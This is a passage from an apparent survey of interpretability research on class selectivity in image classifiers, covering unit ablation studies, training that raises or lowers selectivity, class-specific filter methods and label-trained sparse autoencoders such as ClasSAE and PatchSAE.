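Zhao and colleagues ran a better test of sharing by comparing versions of PS-CBM that differed only in whether concepts came from separate lists for each class, came from a common pool, or were partly shared. The partly shared version had the highest accuracy and CEA. They also varied K, the maximum number of exclusive concepts each class could keep. Accuracy rose sharply when K went from zero to one and levelled off beyond two, while CEA was highest at one.

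Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few class-specific concepts help to tell classes apart. But under the labelling rule, an exclusive concept can be labelled "present" only on images of its own class, so learning to predict the concept is close to learning to predict the class. One exclusive concept per class could therefore raise accuracy by giving the bottleneck a detector for each class, even if the detector ignores the feature the concept is named after.

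## Experiments on the class selectivity of single units

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary classifier has no labels for its hidden units. These units can learn to respond to features that many classes share, but many respond mainly to one class. Researchers have tested whether networks need this selectivity, first by removing units from trained networks and later by changing how selective the units become during training.

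### Removing one unit at a time

Researchers usually remove, or ablate, a unit by setting its activation to zero for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The resulting loss of performance measures how much the network depends on the unit. Morcos and colleagues ablated units in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They then compared the performance loss from each ablation with the unit's class selectivity index.

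If the network relied mainly on class-selective units, removing them should do the most damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so the two were almost unrelated. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately and found that the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

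Morcos and colleagues also compared networks with and without batch normalization, a common training step that rescales activations. In networks with batch normalization, units were less class-selective but carried more information about the classes overall, and performance fell less when many units were removed. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explanations based on such units could be misleading.

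### Losses in particular classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

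Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part. These units affect a small group of classes that share a visible feature, rather than a single class. Accuracy on a few unrelated classes rose slightly when a unit was removed.

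For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. Some of these losses could arise by chance, because the worst of 365 results is likely to look bad, and with 200 test images per class, 10 points is only 20 images. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions in activation space. The largest loss for any class was usually smaller than when they removed a unit, so chance alone does not explain the losses.

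They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. Selecting units by the same measure that is reported favours large drops, but the gap between chosen and random units is wide. Recognition of a class seems to depend heavily on a small group of units.

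The class that loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed is not always the one for which the unit is selective, as Leavitt and Morcos point out in their summary of this work. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most affected class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On networks it had not seen, it was right for 38 percent of units. Guessing at random among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3 percent of the time, so selectivity is informative, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

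Barrett, Morcos and Macke, two of whom had worked on the original experiments, responded to these findings in a 2018 review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They accepted that some selective units are critical for individual classes, but noted that many others are unimportant. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any class had a magnitude of only about 0.22, so selectivity accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation between units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, others for specific classes, and some not at all.

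### Redundancy and the removal of many units

Removing a unit may not change the network's prediction if another unit has the same function. Suppose two units respond to yellow paint, and each adds 2 to the "bus" logit and nothing to "truck". On one photograph, "bus" leads by 3. Removing one of the units leaves "bus" ahead by 1, so the prediction stays the same, but removing both puts "truck" ahead by 1. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the network needs the yellow paint to recognise this bus.

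Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed many units together. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing, and with four hidden layers for CIFAR-10. Each result is an average over 35 or 50 training runs. They measured selectivity by

max over classes y of KL(P(T | y) ‖ P(T)),

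where T records whether the unit is active, P(T) gives the probabilities of the two outcomes over all images, and P(T | y) gives them over the images of class y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in FACE. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active on every image of one class and no others scores log 10, or 2.30. A unit that is active on every image of five classes and no others scores log 2, or 0.69.

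When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as in the earlier experiments. When they ranked the units within each layer separately, selectivity became a useful guide, at least in networks with ReLU. Removing the most selective units first generally did more damage than removing units at random, and removing the least selective first generally did less. The second layer of a network trained on FashionMNIST was an exception, because removing its least selective units first also did more damage than random removal.

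They explain the difference by Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Deeper layers tend to have more selective units, but they are also more redundant, so losing a unit there costs less. Four invented units show how this can happen:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 4 points |
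| B | First | 0.3 | 6 points |
| C | Second | 0.6 | 1 point |
| D | Second | 0.8 | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more. Across all four units, however, the correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy is −0.70.

This cannot be the whole explanation of the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Their networks were mostly convolutional and used batch normalization, and they measured the effect of removing single units. Any of these differences could matter. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks with batch normalization.

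The fourth hidden layer of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 500 units, some of them redundant. Keeping 100 of the highest-ranked units was enough for full accuracy, and the network could still classify until about 250 of the highest-ranked units were removed. Scoring each unit separately cannot reveal this redundancy, because two identical units get the same high score even if the network needs only one of them.

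A score can also miss units that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units and two classes, where an image belongs to the first class when exactly one unit is active and to the second otherwise. Each unit alone can be completely uninformative about the class, and so score zero, but together they identify it perfectly.

Damage from removing a unit also doesn't prove that the network had to learn that unit, because a trained network has adapted to all its units. A network trained without class-selective units might have found another solution that works just as well. Testing this requires changing the training.

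### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos added a selectivity term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α·(mean selectivity index).

They averaged the index over the units of each layer and then over the layers, so that large layers would not dominate. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α = −1, lowering the mean index by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.1. The output layer is exempt. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

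The main experiment used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images from 200 classes. If a unit has selectivity index SI, its mean response to its strongest class is (1 + SI)/(1 − SI) times its mean response to the other classes.

| α | Mean selectivity index | Ratio at that index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

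In the ordinary network, a unit with the average selectivity index responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its strongest class as to the other classes on average. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy by about two points. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy about where it started, and below 0.10 accuracy fell increasingly.

These averages are far below those of a network whose units each respond to only one class. An idealised unit that responds equally to some of the 200 classes and not at all to the others has an index of 0.35 if it responds to about 97 of them, and 0.22 if it responds to about 128. Real units respond less evenly, but the comparison suggests that the units already responded to many classes and that the experiment made them respond to even more. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a network that started with a detector for each class.

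On CIFAR-10, suppressing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but even large reductions lowered it only slightly. Without the extra term, a ResNet20 had a mean index of 0.22. Reducing the index by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points. For a network similar to VGG16, which started at 0.35, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point. The gain on Tiny ImageNet may therefore be specific to that network and dataset, but in all three cases most of the selectivity was unnecessary for good accuracy.

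Promoting selectivity was much more harmful. In the ResNet18, even the smallest positive value tested, α = 0.1, significantly lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent. The decline was steeper in the ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Many of that network's units had stopped responding to any image, which could have explained the decline. Leavitt and Morcos tested this explanation by replacing ReLU with a version that does not set negative values to zero. This eliminated the inactive units, but accuracy still collapsed.

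They also checked whether units had become selective merely because they responded to almost no images. At α = 0.7, most units in the ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 percent of the images, although accuracy had fallen by 5 points. Accuracy may have fallen because units selective for one class are less useful for recognising the others, but the experiment did not test this directly.

The effect also depended on the layer. In the ResNet18, penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy, but penalising it in only the last three raised accuracy by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak. In the ResNet20, the same penalty had little or no effect in the first three layers and lowered accuracy in the last three. Some class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where many methods extract concepts.

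### Selectivity in other directions

A penalty on the selectivity of units could leave the class information in place but spread it over combinations of units. Suppose a dataset has two classes, and the activations of two units are (2, 1) on every bus and (1, 2) on every truck. Each unit has an index of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1 for buses and −1 for trucks. Adding 1 to both results, so that neither is negative, gives 2 and 0, so this combination of the units has an index of 1, the maximum.

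Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first compared the activations of different networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by rotations of the activations. If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity into new directions, penalised networks should have been as similar to ordinary networks as to one another. They were less similar to ordinary networks, except in the ResNet18 with the weakest penalty.

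Next, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. They found these directions on one set of images and measured their selectivity on another. These directions were always more selective than the units, as expected from a search for high selectivity. But their selectivity, averaged over the layers, also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity overall and not just moved it from single units to other directions.

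In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity that the search could recover hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output layer may protect this selectivity. This seems plausible, because an accurate classifier must be able to separate the classes by the time it computes the logits. In the last hidden layer, each class's weight vector w is itself a direction along which images of that class should generally score high.

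This exception matters for concept-based explanations because methods such as ACE and CRAFT usually take activations from late layers and represent concepts as directions. Directions in those layers can therefore be class-selective even if single units have low selectivity. A class-selective direction also doesn't have to represent a class-specific part. For example, the direction for "bus" can combine wheels, yellow paint and windows, which all occur in other classes.

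### Selective units in the first epochs of training

If networks don't need most of their class selectivity, it is puzzling that they learn it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the units of a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training set). Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, which are successive groups of layers. It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

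In the fully trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random units in the first three modules, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage in the last module. Ranadive and colleagues repeated the removals at different stages of training. In the first and third modules, the network depended more on selective units during the early epochs than later, although removing random units was more harmful at every stage. This trend was less clear in the second module.

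To test whether the early rise in class selectivity was necessary, Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three modules with a strength of α = −20. The network learned much less well throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but accuracy was almost unaffected when it began after five epochs. Starting it after the first epoch also did little harm, so the critical period seems to be the first epoch. When they turned the penalty off after a few epochs, the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 further epochs.

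The harm from suppressing early selectivity is compatible with the gain on Tiny ImageNet, where the penalty also applied from the start. That gain was greatest at α = −1, where Ranadive and colleagues found little effect. They found clear harm at −5 and beyond. They also found that promoting selectivity in the early epochs did not help, so learning seems to benefit from some selectivity but not from more than the network develops by itself.

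Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training. Early and late layers represented images similarly during the first epochs, which would allow late layers to use class information from early ones almost unchanged. As training continues, the network could develop better features and rely less on this shortcut. The similarity between layers is consistent with this account but does not prove it, and the researchers leave the mechanism open. If they are right, some class-selective units in a trained network are left over from early training, and their activity is a poor guide to how the trained network makes decisions.

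### High scores for poor detectors

All these experiments depend on how researchers measure selectivity. Gale and colleagues compared several measures on the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. In the second fully connected layer, about two-thirds of the units they examined (1,487 of 2,239) had a class selectivity index above 0.9, making them highly selective by that measure.

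Precision, a second common measure, is the largest share of a unit's 60 most strongly activating images that belongs to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. One unit in the first fully connected layer had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies. Its selectivity index was 0.92, which means that its average response to Monarchs was 24 times its average response to the other classes.

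But the 59 pictures were only about 5 percent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset. Another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all, and the rest produced responses over its whole range. Precision depends only on the strongest responses and the selectivity index depends only on averages, so neither measures how well the unit separates Monarchs from everything else.

Gale and colleagues therefore treated each unit as a detector that reports a class whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored it by

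informedness = hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1,

where the hit rate is the share of the class's images above the threshold and the correct rejection rate is the share of all other images below it. A perfect detector scores 1. The best unit reached 0.91, again for Monarchs.

Even this unit would be a poor Monarch detector, because Monarchs make up only 0.17 percent of the images. A detector that found every Monarch but also responded to 5 percent of the other images would give 1,241 hits and about 36,000 false alarms. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the images above the threshold for the best unit were not Monarchs. According to their image counts, the figure can be at most about 98 percent, but at either rate the unit could not be used alone to recognise the species.

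A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses most of the class. With a threshold high enough to exclude every other class, the best unit found 8 percent of the images of its class. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. They acknowledge that how strict this standard should be is partly a matter of terminology. A unit can help the network recognise Monarchs without being a Monarch detector, and they suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that occurs more often in Monarchs than in other classes.

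A unit's preferred class can also be misleading about what the unit responds to. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate individual units and asked people whether the images had an object in common. People saw dogs in the images for one unit in the last convolutional layer, and the real photograph that activated that unit most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

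They also examined three units from larger networks that another method, Network Dissection, had identified as the best matches for the concept "bus". Network Dissection compares the places where a unit is active with hand-labelled regions of images. On average, the units responded more to school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses than to other classes, but none met the precision criterion for an object detector. A unit can therefore match a labelled concept better than any other unit in its network and still be an unreliable object detector.

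### Selectivity for a class and selectivity for a concept

The experiments used only image classifiers with convolutional or fully connected layers, and the deepest was ResNet-50. Leavitt and Morcos caution that their findings may depend on the benchmark datasets they used. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so results from convolutional networks may not carry over to their units.

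A more basic limitation is that class selectivity differs from selectivity for a concept such as wheels, which several classes can share. Morcos and colleagues did not measure feature selectivity, and they say it is unclear whether their results extend to it. The finding that networks can do without much class selectivity therefore doesn't imply that they can do without units for recognisable concepts.

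Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's largest effect on any one class was more closely related to its class selectivity than to its match with a labelled visual concept. They interpret this as a sign that units for concepts spread their contribution over many classes, as one would expect of shared concepts.

The difference is greatest for simple features such as edges at a particular angle, which occur in pictures of almost every class. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing the units most selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones. According to Amjad and colleagues, the damage came from removing units in shallow layers, and removing units from deeper layers had little overall effect.

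## Networks trained so that each unit answers to one class

Most hidden units in an ordinary network respond to many classes, so an explanation that assigns each unit a single class is usually wrong. Some researchers keep this kind of explanation and train the units to be class-specific, which makes the explanation accurate if the training works. ProtoPNet applies a similar idea to prototypes. The methods below train convolutional filters or the entries of a sparse autoencoder to be class-specific.

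### A loss for one part of one category

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to make each filter near the end of a network detect one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without part labels. They added a loss that compares each filter's feature map with a set of templates. An n by n map has n² positive templates, one for each place where the part could appear, and one negative template for images without the part.

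A positive template has the value τ at its centre and lower values further away. On a 14 by 14 map, it reaches −τ seven steps from the centre. The negative template is −τ everywhere. The method measures how well a map fits a template by multiplying the two position by position and adding the results. A map with a single activation of 10 has a fit of 10τ with the template centred on it. A map with two activations of 5, at least seven steps apart, has a best fit of 5τ − 5τ = 0. A map with no activations has a fit of 0 with the negative template, and any activation lowers that fit.

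The loss for a filter is

−Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) log[p(x|T) / p(x)],

where the first sum runs over the templates T, the second runs over the filter's maps for the training images, and p(x|T) is proportional to the exponential of the fit. This is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates. Each filter's category is the one whose images activate it most on average. Training improves the fit with a positive template on images of that category and with the negative template on all other images. It therefore favours a single peak on one category and silence on the rest.

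The network also masks the map with the positive template centred on the strongest activation, which removes activity elsewhere in the map. It applies this mask to images of every category, because the category of a new image is unknown. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) add in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer version of the work, that the strength of a filter's activation does not separate its category from the others well enough for classification. The loss thus discourages a filter from activating on other categories but does not prevent it.

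Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy with and without their method on six kinds of animals from the PASCAL VOC Part dataset. One task was to tell the six apart, and the other was to recognise a single kind of animal among other images.

| Network | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, filter loss | Single animal, ordinary | Single animal, filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 81.9% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
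| VGG-S | 78.2% | 86.1% | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 89.7% | 91.6% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

They suggest that accuracy on six animals improved because clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. The constrained networks also had an extra convolutional layer and the masks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Leavitt and Morcos, by contrast, found that accuracy dropped when they rewarded selectivity on 200 classes. One possible reason for the difference is that the VGG networks had many filters available for each class, with 512 in the new layer, or about 85 for each of the six animals.

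The main gain was in how consistently each filter detected one body part. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a filter's strongest activations overlapped sufficiently with the same labelled part. For VGG-16 on six animals, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.90. The distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head also varied about half as much between images. These results support the claim that each filter detects one part, but they don't test whether it responds to only one category. The overlap score used only images of the filter's own category, and the distance score used the landmarks of one category per filter. A filter that detected cat heads perfectly and also responded to every dog head could therefore score as well on both as one that responded only to cat heads.

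Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) go further in *PICNN*, saying that these filters are not class-specific because training does not take classes into account. This seems inconsistent with a loss that assigns every filter a category, but the published scores are not enough to determine whether the filters are class-specific.

### A gate between filters and classes

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) restricts which classes each filter can help recognise during training. Its class-specific gate is a table with a row for each class, a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer, and values between 0 and 1. During some epochs, the network multiplies each filter's activation by the gate value for the image's true class. If a wheel filter has a value of 1 for cars and trucks and 0 for everything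 else, it works normally on pictures of cars and trucks and contributes nothing on pictures of cats. The network doesn't use the gate in the other epochs or when it classifies images after training.

The network and the gate learn together by minimising

ordinary cross-entropy + λ₁·(cross-entropy with the gate) + λ₂·(penalty if the gate values add up to more than g).

Every filter must have a gate value of 1 for at least one class, so training cannot meet the limit g by closing a filter completely.

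Accuracy without the gate rose slightly on small datasets, from 91.7 to 91.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 84.5 to 85.2 percent on six kinds of animals. On ImageNet it fell from 69.8 to 67.8 percent.

To measure class-specificity, Liang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a filter's activation and whether the image belongs to a given class. They took each filter's highest value over the classes and averaged these values over the filters. On CIFAR-10 the score rose from 0.112 to 0.160, about half of the 0.325 it would reach if every filter separated one class perfectly from the other nine. The ImageNet scores, which rose from 0.551 to 0.626, cannot be on the same scale, because mutual information cannot exceed 0.008 for a class that makes up a thousandth of the images.

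When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with high gate values for "plane" from the constrained CIFAR-10 network, it could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network with the same architecture and training images still recognised planes after losing the 10 percent of its filters that were most active on them. The removed filters were therefore necessary for recognising planes in the constrained network but not in the ordinary one. Someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use cannot do so by training a gated copy and explaining that instead. They would have to replace the classifier with the copy.

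Liang and colleagues report two practical gains that could justify such a replacement. The activation map of a single filter located most kinds of animals more accurately. For cats, its average overlap with the labelled region rose from 0.38 to 0.47. The network's activations also made it easier to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Such an image tends to resemble its original class in early layers and the attacker's target class in late ones, and the mismatch should be clearer when late filters are class-specific. With the most training data, a detector's error rate fell from 4.1 to 3.3 percent for one common attack and from 6.5 to 5.9 percent for another. Single-pixel attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time instead of 14 percent, though Liang and colleagues only guess at the reason.

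### Reading the label from the gate

The gate depends on the true class, so it can reveal that class to the next layer. Suppose two filters each produce an activation of 1 on every image, and the gate assigns the first to buses and the second to trucks. The gated output is then (1, 0) for every bus and (0, 1) for every truck, so the next layer can classify them perfectly, even though the ungated output is (1, 1) for every image and carries no information. High accuracy with the gate is therefore not evidence that the filters detect anything.

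Guo and colleagues encountered this problem in PICNN, which assigns a cluster of filters to each class. When they used the true label to choose the cluster, the loss for the masked network quickly fell to zero. They solved this by choosing the cluster at random according to the class probabilities that the full network predicts, so the choice contains no information beyond what the network has found in the image. They also measured accuracy with only the chosen cluster and with only the other filters. If the clusters are class-specific in their effect, accuracy should stay high with the chosen cluster and fall sharply without it.

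Liang and colleagues use the true label to set the gate, which leaks the label to the network. They also train the network without the gate and report accuracies from running it that way, so the leak can't inflate those accuracies. It may still weaken the pressure on filters to become class-specific.

### A wheel that two classes need

Strictly assigning each filter to one class causes problems when cars and trucks have the same wheels. If the only wheel filter is assigned to cars, the network has to recognise trucks without it. If each class gets its own copy, a truck's wheel activates both copies, so neither responds to only one class. The car filter can stay inactive on trucks only by responding to something besides the wheel, such as the surrounding bodywork, and calling it a wheel filter would then be as misleading as the name of the "tail" concept in PS-CBM.

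Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that two categories do not share parts. Their example is that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings. This assumption may hold for animal heads, which most of their filters detected, but it is less plausible for wheels. The original version leaves filters for shared parts to future work. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) relaxes the requirement so that a group of filters should respond to a part found in very few categories.

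Liang and colleagues consider strict exclusivity unrealistic because classes often share high-level features, and their gate lets a filter serve several classes. The limit g determines how much sharing occurs. On CIFAR-10 they set it so low that each filter's gate values could add up to only 1, enough for one class, and the average they report matches that. But they also report in their appendix that about 4 of the 64 filters were shared in 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with this limit.

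On ImageNet, classes must share filters because the layer has only 512 filters for 1,000 classes. The gate values added up to about 1.6 per filter, or roughly 820 in total, so well over a hundred classes could not have had even one fully open filter. This shortage might help explain the lower accuracy, but no experiment tested this explanation.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues fixed the gate in advance. Each CIFAR-10 class had six filters of its own, and all classes shared four more. The filters most active on different classes were about half as correlated as in an ordinary network. When the gated network misclassified images, classes such as car and truck activated filters in similar patterns, and Liang and colleagues attribute these errors to features that both classes have.

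### ClasSAE: a dictionary that learns from class labels

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and uses class labels to train a sparse autoencoder. The main experiments use the vectors that CLIP ViT-L/14 computes for ImageNet pictures. Training fits a dictionary of 16,384 entries to reconstruct these vectors, along with a table M of affinities, which give how strongly each entry belongs to each class on a scale from 0 to 1. The affinities must add up to an average of 40 per entry, but their distribution is learned, so one entry may serve a single class while another serves dozens.

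For each image, the score of class c is

s(c) = (1/k) Σ p(i) M(i, c),

where k is the number of active entries and p(i) is close to 1 if entry i is active and close to 0 otherwise. The score is thus the share of active entries that belong to the class, regardless of how strongly they are active. Suppose a picture of a bus activates entries for wheels, windows, yellow paint and asphalt. If wheels and windows belong to both "bus" and "truck", yellow paint only to "bus", and asphalt to neither, the scores are 0.75 for "bus" and 0.5 for "truck". As in the earlier example of a bus and a truck, the wheel cancels out.

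Training minimises the reconstruction error, a small penalty for entries that never become active, and 0.2 times

−s(y) + log Σ exp s(c),

where y is the true class and the sum runs over all classes. This last term falls when the true class scores higher relative to the others. It changes both the affinities and the choice of active entries, so the dictionary itself adapts to the classes.

Despite the class labels, most dictionary entries cannot be strictly class-specific. An idealised entry that is equally active on 40 of 1,000 classes has a concept-label entropy of 3.69, whereas an entry active on only one class would have an entropy of zero. Strict exclusivity would not suit this design, because each image activates about 380 entries and each class would have only about 16 of its own. The true class could therefore account for at most about 4 percent of an image's active entries.

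Stępień and colleagues contrast this with *SAEmnesia* (2025), which gives each concept a single dedicated entry so that users can erase the concept from an image generator. They argue that sharing entries avoids duplicates and lets users remove the entries exclusive to one class while keeping those that other classes need. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also objects to one entry per concept, because detailed or composite meanings can be spread over several features. Still, a single entry is easy to find and switch off, and *SAEmnesia* reports better erasure than dictionaries trained without labels.

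### What the labels gain and cost

Stępień and colleagues compared three versions of ClasSAE with six kinds of sparse autoencoder trained without labels. ClasSAE and ClasSAE Hard, like BatchTopK, keep the largest activations in each batch of images. The two differ in how they calculate gradients. ClasSAE L1 and the standard autoencoder penalise the total size of the activations. For the autoencoders trained without labels, the researchers calculated affinities afterwards from how often each entry was active on each class.

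| Dictionary | Variance explained | Affinity match on new images | Accuracy | Edit score, 20 entries | Edit score, 600 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.41 | 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Standard | 89.9% | 0.56 | 76.0% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 0.82 | 75.0% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 0.85 | 78.9% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| ClasSAE L1 | 86.4% | 0.85 | 79.9% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
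| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The affinity match is the average cosine similarity between an entry's affinities and those calculated from images not used in training. It was much higher with ClasSAE, and it fell almost to zero when the labels were shuffled, so the affinities reflect real differences between the classes.

The predicted class is the one with the highest score s(c), so accuracy is measured without training a separate classifier. ClasSAE L1 was the most accurate, but the standard autoencoder came within four points. BatchTopK's accuracy of 0.2 percent does not show that its dictionary lacks information about classes, because the score ignores the size of activations. BatchTopK's editing results also required that simple classifiers could recognise classes from its output.

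The edit scores measure how much more removing a class's entries harms a classifier for that class than classifiers for other classes. ClasSAE scored better than the others with 600 entries removed and much worse with 20. Stępień and colleagues attribute the weaker result to ClasSAE needing more entries to represent a class. In another test, with one classifier for all classes, erasing a class with ClasSAE Hard lowered accuracy on the remaining classes by 1.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the standard autoencoder. Training with labels therefore makes large edits more precise, but it doesn't produce a single entry that a user could switch off to remove a class.

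ClasSAE leaves 6.6 percent of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained, compared with 2.7 percent for BatchTopK, which selects active entries in the same way. With shuffled labels, ClasSAE leaves only 2.3 percent unexplained, so the loss comes from fitting the dictionary to the classes. CLIP is the same in every case, so an entry's link to "Siamese cat" is a fact about the dictionary, which was trained to separate ImageNet's classes. Other dictionaries describe the same vectors more accurately but follow those classes less closely.

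## Concept dictionaries learned from all classes at once

ClasSAE's entries follow ImageNet's classes partly because its training used the class labels. A dictionary trained without labels on images from every class can learn one wheel concept for all vehicles or a separate one for each vehicle class. The result is evidence about how the network represents wheels, but it also depends on the dictionary's settings.

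### PatchSAE: one dictionary for every patch

Lim and colleagues used ImageNet images to train a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE on the image encoder of a CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The encoder divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and computes one vector for each patch and one for the whole picture. PatchSAE takes these 197 vectors from the eleventh of the encoder's twelve layers and reconstructs each one from a dictionary of 49,152 entries, of which about 149 are active on average.

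PatchSAE computes activations for each patch, so it shows where in a picture an entry is active. To get one number per picture, Lim and colleagues count the patches on which the entry's activation exceeds 0.2. They add these counts over all pictures of a class to get the entry's activity for that class. In one example, an entry for hens was active on two pictures of hens in different settings, while entries for the colour yellow and for a net were active on only one of them.

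Lim and colleagues sorted the entries by label entropy. Entries with low entropy tended to represent something close to a single class, while interpretable entries with high entropy often represented a style that many classes share. One entry responded to the printed word "milk". High entropy alone does not identify a shared concept, because many entries that were rarely and weakly active also had high entropy but no recognisable meaning.

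A second statistic, the standard deviation of the class numbers, helps distinguish entries active on related classes from those active on unrelated ones. ImageNet's numbering partly follows a hierarchy of meanings, so related animals have similar numbers. Suppose one entry is equally active on four dog breeds numbered 200, 205, 210 and 215, and another on four unrelated classes numbered 20, 300, 600 and 950. Both entries have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39, but the standard deviations are about 6 and 346. Lim and colleagues expect an entry for dogs to resemble the first case and an entry for blue things the second.

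The statistic does not distinguish an entry for blue things from one that responds to several unrelated things, because both have widely scattered labels. It also works poorly for wheels, because the standard numbering lists most objects roughly alphabetically, which scatters the vehicles. For example, "ambulance" is 407, "police van" 734 and "school bus" 779.

The layer also affects how closely dictionary entries correspond to classes. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the most active entries in layer 11 represented the bridge, while those in layers 5 and 8 responded to a triangular shape. Triangles can occur in pictures of many classes, so a dictionary from a middle layer would probably contain more shared concepts than one from layer 11.

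### Removing the most active entries of a class

To test whether the entries matter for classification, Lim and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 11 with PatchSAE's reconstruction and let the rest of CLIP classify the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25 percent with the original activations to 64.82 percent with the reconstruction. It was 0.1 percent with every entry switched off, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

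They then switched off only the entries that were most active on the picture's true class. Accuracy fell steadily as they removed more of these entries. Removing the same number of random entries, or of the entries most active across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number became large. CLIP therefore depended much more on entries that were especially active on the picture's class than on those active almost everywhere.

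An entry that is important for one class may also be important for others. For example, an entry for wheels could be among the most active for buses, trucks and police vans, and removing it could lower accuracy on all three. Lim and colleagues removed entries for one class at a time and measured accuracy on that class's pictures, so the experiment does not show how many classes depend on the same entry.

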